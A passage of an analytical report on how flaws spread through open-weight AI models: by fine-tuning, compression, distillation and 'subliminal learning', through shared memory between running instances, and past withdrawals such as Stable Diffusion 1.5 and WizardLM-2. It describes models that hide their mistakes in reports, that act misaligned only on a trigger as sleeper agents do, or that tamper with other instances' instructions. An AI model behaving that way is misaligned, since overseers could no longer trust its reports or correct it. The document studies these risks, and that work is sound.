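Evidence on behaviour comes from smaller experiments. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and found that it predicted how aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. A derivative's behaviour therefore depends partly on dispositions its parent already had, including some that may not have shown in the parent's own answers.

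Fine-tuning can also remove a flaw. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made models misaligned by training them on one kind of bad answer, such as poor medical advice or poor summaries of sports news. They then trained these models on good answers, often of a completely different kind. In most combinations, misalignment fell almost to zero. A firm could therefore repair a flaw without knowing it existed.

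Repair may be harder than these results suggest, for two reasons. First, *An Emergent Mirage* reported what looked like almost instant repair, but traced much of it to differences in the length of the training answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. Second, the flaws in these experiments had been added recently to models with extensive safety training. Askin and colleagues suggest this may be why the models returned to good behaviour so easily. The office model learned during its main training to leave out its mistakes, so it may have no better behaviour to return to.

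Compression is a less obvious source of change. The hobbyist shrinks the office model for a laptop by *quantisation*, which stores each weight with less precision. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes earlier findings that some safety flaws lie dormant in the full model until it is compressed to four bits per weight. It also cites a study in which compression restored up to 83% of the sensitive information that training had removed. The developer's tests of the full model may therefore be a poor guide to how the laptop version behaves.

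People also *merge* models, combining the weights of several into one. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a well-chosen merge can restore safety lost in fine-tuning. But someone has to be trying to restore it, and a person who merges two models to get better poetry may not check whether the result is safe.

Ordinary tests can miss a flaw that appears only under certain conditions. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. They connect this with research on "sleeper agents", models whose hidden behaviour persisted through safety training. Many derivatives could inherit a flaw like this because no one adapting the model would see a reason to remove it.

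If a flaw had a 90% chance of surviving each time someone made a new version of a model, it would survive three generations in about 73% (0.9³) of lines of descent, and ten generations in about 35%. The 90% figure is only an illustration; the real chance is unknown and surely differs between a light compression and a long fine-tuning run. But a trait can be quite easy to lose at each step and still remain common for several generations.

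### Inheritance through a model's outputs

The rival firm that distilled the office model could have copied its flaw even though it copied no weights. If the firm trained its own model on thousands of reports that leave out mistakes, that model would learn to leave them out too. A careful firm might filter out such reports first, but that may not be enough, because a model can pass on a trait through outputs that seem unrelated to it. This is called *subliminal learning*.

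van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the original experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues. They told a "teacher" model that it loved, say, pandas, and had it continue 30,000 sequences of random numbers. After discarding anything except properly formatted numbers, they kept 10,000 sequences and fine-tuned a "student" on them. The student was the same model as the teacher but without the instruction about pandas. A second student learned from numbers that the model had produced without any such instruction. The researchers then asked both students about their favourite animal.

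The effect also held for several animals and was even larger for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that was supposed to love Donald Trump, a Qwen student answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple statistical test could hardly distinguish the two sets of panda numbers. For dogs, tigers and elephants, however, the Qwen student became less likely to name the animal, and Ministral, a European model, showed almost no effect for any trait.

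Researchers partly understand why numbers can carry a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work showing that the transfer depends mostly on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different things. It also describes a finding that an instruction such as "you love pandas" acts roughly like a constant push on the teacher's internal activity. By learning to reproduce the teacher's numbers, the student learns a similar push and so picks up the preference.

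If this explanation is right, the transfer should depend on teacher and student starting from the same weights, because the same push could have a quite different effect inside another model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested this by training Qwen on numbers from OLMo, an unrelated open model, and OLMo on numbers from Qwen. No preference for cats, dogs or tigers rose by more than 1.3 percentage points, and most fell.

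A flaw can also pass between models that don't share a base. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes datasets of answers to open-ended questions that carried biases between model families such as Gemma and GPT. Filters didn't reliably remove the bias, even when they were set up to look for it specifically. Fairly simple methods of comparing texts could detect it, however, so the signal was in the words.

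Most of these experiments tested harmless preferences, but misalignment can be passed on in the same way. Askin and colleagues altered a Llama model so that it gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, then used it to teach student models that started from the original Llama. The original gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. The researchers tried three training methods, using varied everyday prompts and maths problems.

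| How the student learned | Misaligned after everyday prompts | Misaligned after maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Writing its own answers, with the teacher scoring each word | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities for each next word | 71.5% | 31.8% |

For the everyday prompts, the researchers first removed the teacher's visibly misaligned answers. In the middle row, the student never saw any text by the teacher, but matching the misaligned teacher's probabilities on correct reference answers to maths problems still raised the student's misalignment rate to 21.8%. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the content of the data. An aligned teacher brought misaligned students almost back to normal.

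*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extended the result to training in which a judge model gives each of the student's answers a single score, and found that the student could pick up a hidden trait of the judge. The inherited trait can also differ from the original. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teacher models a favourite colour and found that a student's preference for a different colour could rise more than its preference for the teacher's favourite.

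*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the main challenge to all this. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. A student model that had learned a preference for wolves named them in about 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training. Without those instructions, it named them in only 13%, close to the 9% for an untrained model.

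This seriously limits what the number experiments show, and perhaps the misalignment results too, because Askin and colleagues also used LoRA. But LoRA is popular because it takes little compute, so a small firm or a hobbyist would likely use it. For the office model, the risk is greatest if the software firm has the original model write practice material for its own derivative, since the two share a base. The rival firm started from a different model, so the ordinary route matters more there, in which a model learns to leave out mistakes by training on reports that omit them.

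### Chosen flaws and flaws that come along

Variation and inheritance only keep a flaw in circulation. For it to become more common within a population of copies, people must copy the versions that have it faster than the others. Small differences in speed add up. Suppose that 1% of copies belong to a flawed variant and that people copy it 1.10 times as fast per month as the rest. The ratio of flawed copies to others after t months is then

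(0.01 ÷ 0.99) × 1.10ᵗ

After 48 months the ratio is about 0.98, so the flawed variant has about 49% of all copies. If people copy it only 0.95 times as fast, its share falls to about 0.09%. These illustrative figures assume that the relative speed never changes, every copy keeps the flaw, and no new model replaces the whole population.

A flaw that makes people copy a model more often can still decline if copies don't always inherit it. If each month brings a complete new generation and the flaw survives with a probability of 0.9, the advantage of 1.10 shrinks to 1.10 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the flawed variant declines to about 0.6% after 48 months. A rare flaw spreads only if the extra copying outweighs the losses from adaptation.

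The calculation is the same whatever the reason for the faster copying, but the reason affects what people can do about it. People might copy the office model because its reports sound finished, which they do because they leave out the mistakes. In that case people are selecting *for* the flaw without meaning to. Or they might copy the model because it is good with spreadsheets, and the flaw comes along with that skill. Biologists call this *hitchhiking* when a gene becomes common because it sits next to a useful one.

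If the flaw is a hitchhiker, people should be happy to switch to a repaired version that is just as good with spreadsheets, but if they are selecting for the flaw, they will prefer the old version. Offering people two versions that differ only in the flaw would test this directly. The experiments on flattery described earlier did roughly this, and participants were more willing to return to the flattering version. There is no such evidence for most other kinds of misalignment. None of the studies of fine-tuning or distillation above tracked how often people copied the resulting models, so differential fitness is the least tested of Lewontin's conditions.

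Hitchhiking may well be the more important route, because the flaw doesn't need to have any advantage. It can spread just because people want the model and don't notice the flaw. A flaw in a popular original starts in 100% of its copies rather than 1%. If it then has a 90% chance of surviving each adaptation, most third-generation versions still have it.

### Breeding or evolution in the wild

Hendrycks's critics mostly accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that dog breeding also meets them. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people decided which dogs would breed and often killed the aggressive ones. Boudry and Friederich call this *domestication* and argue that AI is still domesticated, since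 people decide which systems to build, release and copy. Undirected evolution does tend to produce selfish creatures, but they see no compelling case that a competitive market would.

They also doubt that AI develops through the gradual accumulation of small changes that natural selection requires. Engineers borrow ideas from competitors, combine designs from different lineages and sometimes start again from scratch. This objection somewhat weakens the 48-month illustration, because four years is a very long time in AI. Few people would now choose a chatbot from late 2022. A developer who replaces a model every year can end a flawed lineage before selection has had much effect. But replacement doesn't help if the new model learned from the old one's outputs, or if the same way of scoring reports produced the same flaw again.

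Competition can also make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, where airlines had to compete on safety because passengers cared about it, regulators insisted on it and a disaster could ruin a company. People might likewise prefer safe models, and a developer could advertise a repaired version. In the illustration with a speed of 0.95, even a mild preference would be effective if it lasted. But a clinic can prefer the safer version only if it can tell which one that is, and this is harder than noticing a plane crash because a report that leaves out the model's mistakes looks better than one that includes them.

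Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems are unusually opaque, and compare them to crops bred before genetics, which sometimes unexpectedly turned poisonous. They argue that this opacity still doesn't make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness. This seems right and answers Hendrycks well, but it is a weaker answer to the problem of the office model, whose flaw is not selfishness and could be passed on through any number of deliberate choices. Breeders who choose bulldogs for their flat faces control every mating and still get dogs that struggle to breathe. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

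A harder case is a system that understands how people select and hides its faults to pass. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so selection can't have made it selfish. To count as Darwinian, the deception would also have to build up over many generations without the system's designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair point about where selfishness comes from, but if training had already produced such a system for some other reason, careful selection by its users would not reliably remove it.

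Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. Responding in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepts a distinction of this kind but thinks the dangerous scenario is further off than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note that both sides consider uncontrolled evolution a grave threat, and argue that uncertainty about its timing should not delay precautions.

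Open-weight models fit neither scenario well. People make every copy, as breeders do, but there are thousands of breeders with different aims, and none of them controls the population. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, Müller and colleagues recommend keeping the reproduction of AI systems under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". Humans control the reproduction of open-weight models, but not centrally. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply the distinction. For open-weight models, useful measurements would include how often a known flaw survives adaptation and whether versions with it gain or lose users.

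### Spread between running copies

Misalignment can also spread without anyone making a new model. A running copy of a model, or *instance*, responds to the text it is given, which can include notes, code and messages written by other instances. If one instance starts to behave badly and leaves traces in a shared file, others may read the file and continue the pattern without any change to their weights.

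*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that misalignment spreading during deployment is the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently and adversarially misaligned in the near future. A model with bad motives from the start has to hide them throughout training and testing, whereas one that turns bad only in rare situations might show no sign of it in testing because those situations never come up. For example, an instance working on an especially ambitious task might begin to pursue a long-term goal of its own. The goal could then reach other instances through a shared codebase, memory files or the internet. A more capable instance might deliberately tamper with the instructions that others receive or the servers they run on.

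The post's real-world example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood Research treats this as a trait that began as an oddity and spread through internet content while the system was in use. The post gives the episode only a few lines and doesn't establish how much of Grok's behaviour came from reading earlier posts and how much from its training or instructions. The episode also involved a grotesque public persona, which people noticed quickly, rather than a hidden plan. The experiment with six coding agents described earlier is better evidence for the mechanism, because a belief that researchers gave to one agent turned up in the memory files of others.

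This kind of spread is in principle easier to reverse than a flaw in the weights, because an operator who clears the shared memory and restores the original instructions should get the original behaviour back. But the operator has to know which text is responsible, and Redwood Research raises the possibility that harmless-looking text could pass on a trait much as the random numbers did. Comparing the weights with the originals wouldn't expose the problem, because the weights haven't changed.

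Demand matters here too, because customers want AI agents with long-term memory and access to shared code. When a firm copies another firm's successful instructions or codebase, it also copies whatever earlier AI instances wrote there. The clinics that use the office model could pass a bad habit to each other this way without exchanging a model.

Tests before release can't rule this out, because they happen before a model has accumulated any of this material. Redwood Research found that Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos discussed the problem explicitly, but that comparable documents from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta did not. Anthropic wasn't too worried, mainly because it judged that Mythos wasn't good enough at making and secretly carrying out long-term plans. Redwood Research largely agreed and thought such spread quite unlikely with the models of the time, but it expected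 that reason to stop holding soon. Newer models have since overtaken that version of Mythos.

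## How far open-weight models spread and what remains after withdrawal

Records from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, provide some of the evidence on copying that the fine-tuning and distillation experiments lacked. They show how often people download each model's files and, less reliably, which models people built from others. Together with news reports, they also make it possible to trace two models after their developers withdrew them.

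### What the counts leave out

A *download count* is the number of times people or programs fetched a model's files from one site. If a hospital group downloads the office model once and installs it on 400 computers, that counts as one download. If a software company's test server fetches the model every morning, checks that it loads and deletes it, that counts as 365 downloads a year, even if the site counts each user at most once a day. Copies that people pass on through a company network or another website aren't counted.

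Derivatives are better evidence that people found a model worth building on. But outsiders can count a derivative only if its maker publishes it and names the original model. The software firm that adapted the office model for clinics sells its version, so it would probably keep it private. The count can also include derivatives that nobody will use, such as twenty failed training runs uploaded by a student.

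A *lineage graph* links these records, with an arrow from each model to every derivative whose record lists it as a parent. Someone who finds a flaw in a *base model*, the one at the start of a family, can follow the arrows to see where the flaw might have spread. Distilled models usually don't appear in the graph. Neither the graph nor the download counts show how many copies are running today or what they are used for.

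### Five years of downloads

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal logs to study 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removed more than half of the site's 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of downloads. They also hired annotators to examine each week's 200 most popular models for details that the site's records often lack, such as how developers had trained a model. These 2,875 models accounted for about half of all downloads.

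Even after this cleaning, models from before 2023 had a suspiciously large share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to outdated software that keeps fetching old models without anyone meaningfully using them. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M as part of its testing, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Their main results therefore count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

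This rule makes sense for measuring popularity, since a better or more efficient version of a model usually appears within a year. It is less suitable for measuring dependence. Along with the test servers, it excludes users who would find a withdrawal hard, such as a clinic that still downloads a three-year-old model because its record system won't work with a newer one.

With the one-year rule in place, American publishers' share of downloads fell from over 60% before late 2022 to slightly below China's for models created between August 2024 and August 2025. In the earlier period, Google, Meta and OpenAI alone had between 40% and 60% of downloads.

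| Home of the publisher | Downloads, June 2020 to August 2025 | Downloads of models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users (country not recorded) | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| France | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Germany | 4.2% | 0.4% |

The table covers publishers, not users, so it doesn't show where the models are running. More than half of the recent downloads also have no country attached, partly because Longpre and colleagues chose not to look up where individual users live. Downloads are credited to the publisher even if somebody else trained the model. If an online group compresses a Chinese model and uploads the result, for example, the downloads count as "international or online". When Longpre and colleagues instead credited the developer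 of the base model, the American share still fell and the Chinese share still rose.

Groups that compress and repackage other people's models have come to account for a large share of model downloads. In the last year of the data, lmstudio-community, which specialises in this work, had 16.4% of downloads of new models, more than any other publisher and well ahead of DeepSeek (9.6%) and Alibaba's Qwen (4.6%). lmstudio-community and two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, together had over 22%. Among the most popular models, the share of downloads that went to quantised versions rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

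These intermediaries make a flaw harder to repair. If the developer of the office model publishes corrected weights, a person using a compressed copy gets the correction only after the intermediary converts the new weights and the person downloads the new copy. But intermediaries could also make a withdrawal easier, because the developer could reach many people by asking three groups to replace their files.

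Many of the 2.2 billion copies are unlike the office model. In 2025, only about 20% of downloads of the most popular models were for models that write text. Slightly more were for models that sort text into categories or turn it into numbers for a search engine, which have far fewer ways to pursue an outcome nobody wanted. Most of the downloaded models were also small enough to run on modest hardware. A few very large models raised the average size from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

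Developers also publish large models faster than most people can put them to use. Longpre and colleagues infer this because newly created models are bigger on average than downloaded ones, and they think the delay between release and use may exceed a year. If so, a developer who finds a serious flaw in a very large model within the first few months may have fewer operators to persuade than the publicity around the release suggests.

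Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models still account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. The lag of open models behind closed ones therefore matters for withdrawal. As long as only closed models are good enough for the most demanding jobs, a single company can switch off the system that does them. That stops being true once an open model of similar ability is available.

### Family trees

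Laufer and colleagues mapped families of related models. One example is IBM's language model Granite 3.1, whose tree contains the base model and 146 derivatives across five generations. Of the 18 models derived directly from the base model, 13 are quantised versions and 5 are fine-tuned ones. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have derivatives of their own, and one has many more than the other.

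Most families are shallower than this. Of 191,072 fine-tuned models with a recorded parent, 40,922, or about a fifth, also have a recorded grandparent, and 10,965 have a great-grandparent. A few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations, but at the illustrative 90% survival rate per generation used earlier, a flaw would survive that many less than 2% of the time. The many derivatives one or two generations from a flawed base model are therefore more of a worry than the long chains.

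Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, looked at whether people who build on a family move on to its newer members or keep going back to the original. They studied 29,286 models that had both a parent and derivatives. For each one, they looked at the models people published in the next 90 days and counted how many came from the model but not its parent (X), from both (Y), and from the parent but not the model (Z). They then calculated

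index = (X − Z) ÷ (X + Y + Z)

If three new models come from the newer model alone, two from its parent alone and one from both, the index is (3 − 2) ÷ 6, or about 0.17, which means new work has moved slightly towards the newer model. The actual average was −0.53, and the most common result was close to −1, so people mostly went back to the parent. Part of this is arithmetic, because a famous base model has many children and usually attracts more new work than any one of them. Still, a flaw in a popular base model can enter many derivatives directly, and a repaired base model could reach new derivatives just as directly if people switched to it.

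Information about a model deteriorates quickly as it passes down the family tree. Hugging Face models often come with a *model card*, a page where the developer describes the model's purpose and risks. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives had a card with wording that marks it as automatically generated. If the developer of the office model adds a warning to its card that reports may omit the model's mistakes, somebody who downloads a fine-tuned version may never see it, even if the person who made that version did.

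In about 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, the child had a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one. For instance, Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence, which also prohibits certain uses. Gemma derivatives that change licence most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Laufer and colleagues note that some of these changes may violate the original terms, and suggest that the pressure towards openness outweighs any fear of being sued. A developer who relies on a licence to keep some control over a model's later versions can therefore expect a fair number of them to circulate without that licence.

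### Lineage depends on what developers declare

Hugging Face has kept growing since these studies. Wei and colleagues retrieved records for 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports 2.9 million by July. Wei and colleagues could identify a parent for 750,495 models, or about 29%. They had to check tags, configuration files and model cards, because developers may name the parent in any of them.

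Developers don't have to make these declarations, and nobody at Hugging Face checks them. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that over 60% of models on the site have no documented parent. That includes models trained from scratch, which have no parent, so the figure is not the share of derivatives with missing records. That share is harder to measure because it would require knowing every model's true parent.

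Some declarations are also false or disputed. In June 2024, much of a project called Llama3-V turned out to be a copy of another group's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In July 2025, an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied. In both cases, the evidence came from comparing the models themselves, a method that a later section discusses as a possible remedy.

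If records are incomplete, a developer withdrawing a flawed model could fail to warn some of the people who published derivatives. Suppose a base model has 146 derivatives, the same number as Granite 3.1, and half of them have records that correctly lead back to it. A search of the records would miss 73 derivatives. The one-half is an assumption, and the real share could be higher or lower.

The search finds fewer derivatives if the one-half applies to each link instead of each complete record. The developer then needs two correct links to find a derivative of a derivative, which happens a quarter of the time if errors are independent. Granite has 18 children and 128 more distant descendants. On average, the search would find 9 of the children and at most 32 of the others, so it would miss at least 105 of the 146. The real Granite tree avoids this problem only because Laufer and colleagues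 built it from declared relationships, so the 146 exclude any derivative whose maker didn't mention Granite.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a 2022 model that generates images from text. Runway, an American company, created it, and Stability AI paid for the computing power. At first it wasn't clear which of them could withdraw it. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property and later reversed the request, according to *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion on the model's Hugging Face page.

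People later wanted the model withdrawn for a much more serious reason. It had been trained on LAION-5B, a public index of over 5 billion images and their captions. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index included links to child sexual abuse images. According to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*, David Thiel, who wrote the report, called on legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download. Thorn, an organisation that works against child sexual abuse, wrote in a case study for Partnership on AI (2024) that version 1.5 was such a high risk because its training data contained abuse images and also combined explicit images of adults with ordinary images of children.

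This case shows what happens when a developer takes down a very popular open-weight model. The danger comes mainly from people who deliberately use the model to make abuse images, so this is a case of misuse and provides no evidence about how misaligned models behave.

LAION, the non-profit behind the index, withdrew it immediately and eight months later released a new version without more than 2,000 suspect links. Neither change affected models already trained on the old version, and Thiel said the next step was to withdraw those too. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still on Hugging Face at the end of August 2024, when it had over 6 million downloads in a month and was the site's most popular image generator, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, were asked for the article why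 they were hosting the model, and it disappeared from Hugging Face shortly afterwards.

Hugging Face said that it hadn't removed the model, and Runway then confirmed that it had taken the model down itself. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained. The removal came days after a researcher asked the company why the model was still public. The timing suggests that the question contributed to the removal, but Runway's statement didn't mention abuse images, so other hosts had no clear reason to follow. Civitai kept the model and hundreds of derivatives, and told IEEE Spectrum that it didn't know what the training data was and would act only on evidence of misuse.

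Other people uploaded the model to Hugging Face again. One copy came from an account called "sd-legacy", the only member of a group devoted to old Stable Diffusion models. The copy was online by 7 September, little more than a week after the removal. About four months later, according to Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, it was getting 2.98 million downloads a month, roughly half the original's figure for its last month. A later count was 2.36 million.

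Comfy-Org, which Longpre and colleagues list as comfy, uploaded another copy. In *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, the page for this copy, Comfy-Org explains that the model is several generations out of date but that people still need it for things like testing older software, and that one of the files is identical to Runway's. These copies have also been copied. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* reproduces the text of the sd-legacy page, including the example code that downloads the model from sd-legacy's account.

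Longpre and colleagues ranked models created between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. DeepSeek-R1 came first with 2.8%, the sd-legacy copy second with 2.4%, and Comfy-Org's copy fifth with 1.1%, so the two copies together had more downloads than DeepSeek-R1. Comfy-Org's public page shows no downloads because Hugging Face doesn't track them there, so only someone with access to the internal logs could have known how popular the copy was.

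However, the ranking probably overstates how many people chose the model. Longpre and colleagues meant their one-year rule to filter out automatic downloads of old models, but a re-upload gets a new creation date. A model from 2022 therefore counted as new, and downloads by any old software that people had redirected to the copies would have counted as fresh demand. By contrast, the data undercount downloads of the original. They cover only models that were still public at the time of collection, so Runway's page and its millions of downloads are missing.

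The removal did break some things. Diffusers, a software library for running image models, had a function that looked up settings on Runway's page when a user loaded a model of this type from a single file. After the removal, the lookup failed even for users loading a different derivative. Nair, one of the library's developers, told users that loading would still work if they had Runway's files saved on their computer. Everyone else could take the settings from another version, such as DreamShaper, a derivative of the withdrawn model. In the discussion thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, somebody else posted a warning to muhammad-mujtaba-ai telling users of an add-on to switch to another copy.

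The failures lasted only until people found another copy, so for most users the withdrawal only changed where they got the model. When aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for help because the page had vanished and they wanted to train their own version, another user pointed them to the sd-legacy copy.

The Stanford researchers could find the abuse images because LAION-5B was public. But among the most popular models on Hugging Face, the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 and earlier to 39.8% in 2025. A similar problem in a newer model might take longer to find, and people would be copying the model in the meantime.

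### WizardLM-2

Stable Diffusion 1.5 had about two years to spread before Runway removed it, whereas Microsoft's WizardLM-2 had a few hours. *Introducing WizardLM-2* announced the family of language models on 15 April 2024. The WizardLM team, part of Microsoft Research Asia, published the weights of the largest and smallest models straight away and promised the middle one within days. The largest was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

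Microsoft deleted the WizardLM-2 models the same day because the team had not tested them for toxicity, a required step. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" the test because it had not released a model for months and didn't know the new process. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a press report that a Deployment Safety Board at Microsoft must approve every model before publication, and tests whether it will create, for example, violent content.

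By then several people had downloaded the weights, and they uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* doesn't name them and concludes that the model could effectively never be removed from the internet. The new uploads were permitted because the team had released both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the work. A developer can't revoke that licence for people who keep to its terms.

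At least one company that ran open models for paying customers was already offering this one when Microsoft took it down. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes how the firm had rushed to host the model and had barely finished before the withdrawal. OctoAI listed it as an experimental model called "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", because it planned to keep swapping in the best fine-tuned version of Mixtral. The reason was innocent, but anyone searching OctoAI's list for "WizardLM" after the withdrawal would have found nothing.

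The withdrawal disrupted very little because hardly anyone had had time to build on the model. The links in the announcement stopped working, and people in the comments asked where the weights had gone. Some wrongly accused Hugging Face of censorship, and one warned that users could easily set up a rival site. The only part of the release Microsoft could still fully control was the middle-sized model, whose weights it had not yet published.

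The two cases suggest that withdrawing a model quickly helps less than one might hope. Withdrawal after a few hours has the important benefit of preventing people from becoming dependent on the model, but it doesn't prevent copying when many people are waiting for the release. Both models were famous, though, and their developers removed them in public. A model with a few hundred downloads might well disappear for good when its developer deletes it, and such cases rarely make the news.

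### Copies that people make in advance

Developers routinely copy model files to protect their projects against missing files, so many copies exist before anyone thinks of withdrawing a model. *Comic text model mirror* is a page of exact copies kept in case someone deletes, renames or hides the originals. It covers only models from individual accounts, since institutions that have committed to stable hosting seem less likely to remove theirs. *comfyui-template-assets* (2026) contains a set of model files copied in August 2026, after earlier hosts had moved or removed files that working products relied on. The page invites the original developers to request removal, so a developer who knew about this copy could probably get it taken down.

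This is good engineering, and the people who do it don't mean to obstruct anyone. But a clinic's software supplier would have the same reason to keep its own copy of the office model. If the developer deleted the original, the supplier's product would keep working, and nobody at the supplier would have reason to notice the deletion unless someone there read the announcement.

Advance notice of a withdrawal leads to even more copying. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban models designed to recreate real people's likenesses, which users had used to make pornography without those people's consent. It gave the original uploaders short notice before removing the models. Users organised an archive on Discord, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found over 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. A developer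 withdrawing the office model would face an awkward choice, because a clinic needs notice to change its software safely, but that notice also gives everyone else time to save a copy.

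## What happens when people are told to stop using a model they depend on

A clinic that needs notice before it loses the office model already depends on that model, meaning the clinic would lose something it values if it stopped using it. People who depend on a withdrawn model have a reason to keep running it, and they can if they have a saved copy. Two recent withdrawals give some idea of how strong that reason is. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and the US military removed Anthropic's Claude from its systems.

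### Where dependence comes from

Suppose a clinic has used the office model for three years. The receptionists rely on saved prompts that might not work with another model. The record system sends data to the model automatically, so replacing the model means changing and retesting software. The newest staff have never written a referral letter without the model. No other model on the market can fill in the local insurers' forms. One of the doctors talks to the model after bad shifts and would miss it.

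The clinic's dependence therefore comes from its workflows, technical integration, lost skills, a lack of substitutes and attachment to the model. The right remedy depends on which of these dominates. A programmer can rebuild the connection to the record system in a few months, but relearning a skill may take longer, and the doctor may not accept any replacement.

Economists call the cost of changing products, apart from the price of the new one, a *switching cost*. Research that Wu reviews found that these costs varied widely even among online stockbrokers, which offer much the same service. It also found that people can become stuck with a platform because they can't take their data with them. People could become stuck in the same way with a model that has adapted to their habits over three years.

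Switching costs can keep a flawed model in use even when everyone knows about the flaw. Suppose the office model's omissions cost a group of clinics $100,000 a year in corrected records and its patients $400,000 a year in missed treatment. Switching to a sound model would cost the group $600,000, and it plans to buy a new system in three years anyway. Switching now would save the group only $300,000 over those three years, so it keeps the flawed model, even though the same $600,000 would save the group and its patients $1.5 million in total.

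In the first month, before anyone had built anything around the model, switching might have cost only $50,000 and paid for itself in half a year, but nobody knew about the flaw yet. David Collingridge described this problem, known as *Collingridge's dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, changing it has become expensive and slow.

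The dilemma is a tendency, and AI could be a partial exception. Switching gets harder as people build on a model, but easier when a better model appears, which now happens every few months.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Most users lost access to the old model immediately. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying subscribers. According to OpenAI (2026), some of these subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

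The restored GPT-4o service differed slightly from the old one. Wu notes that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. People who wanted GPT-4o back for emotional support may therefore have had less of it than people who used it for brainstorming.

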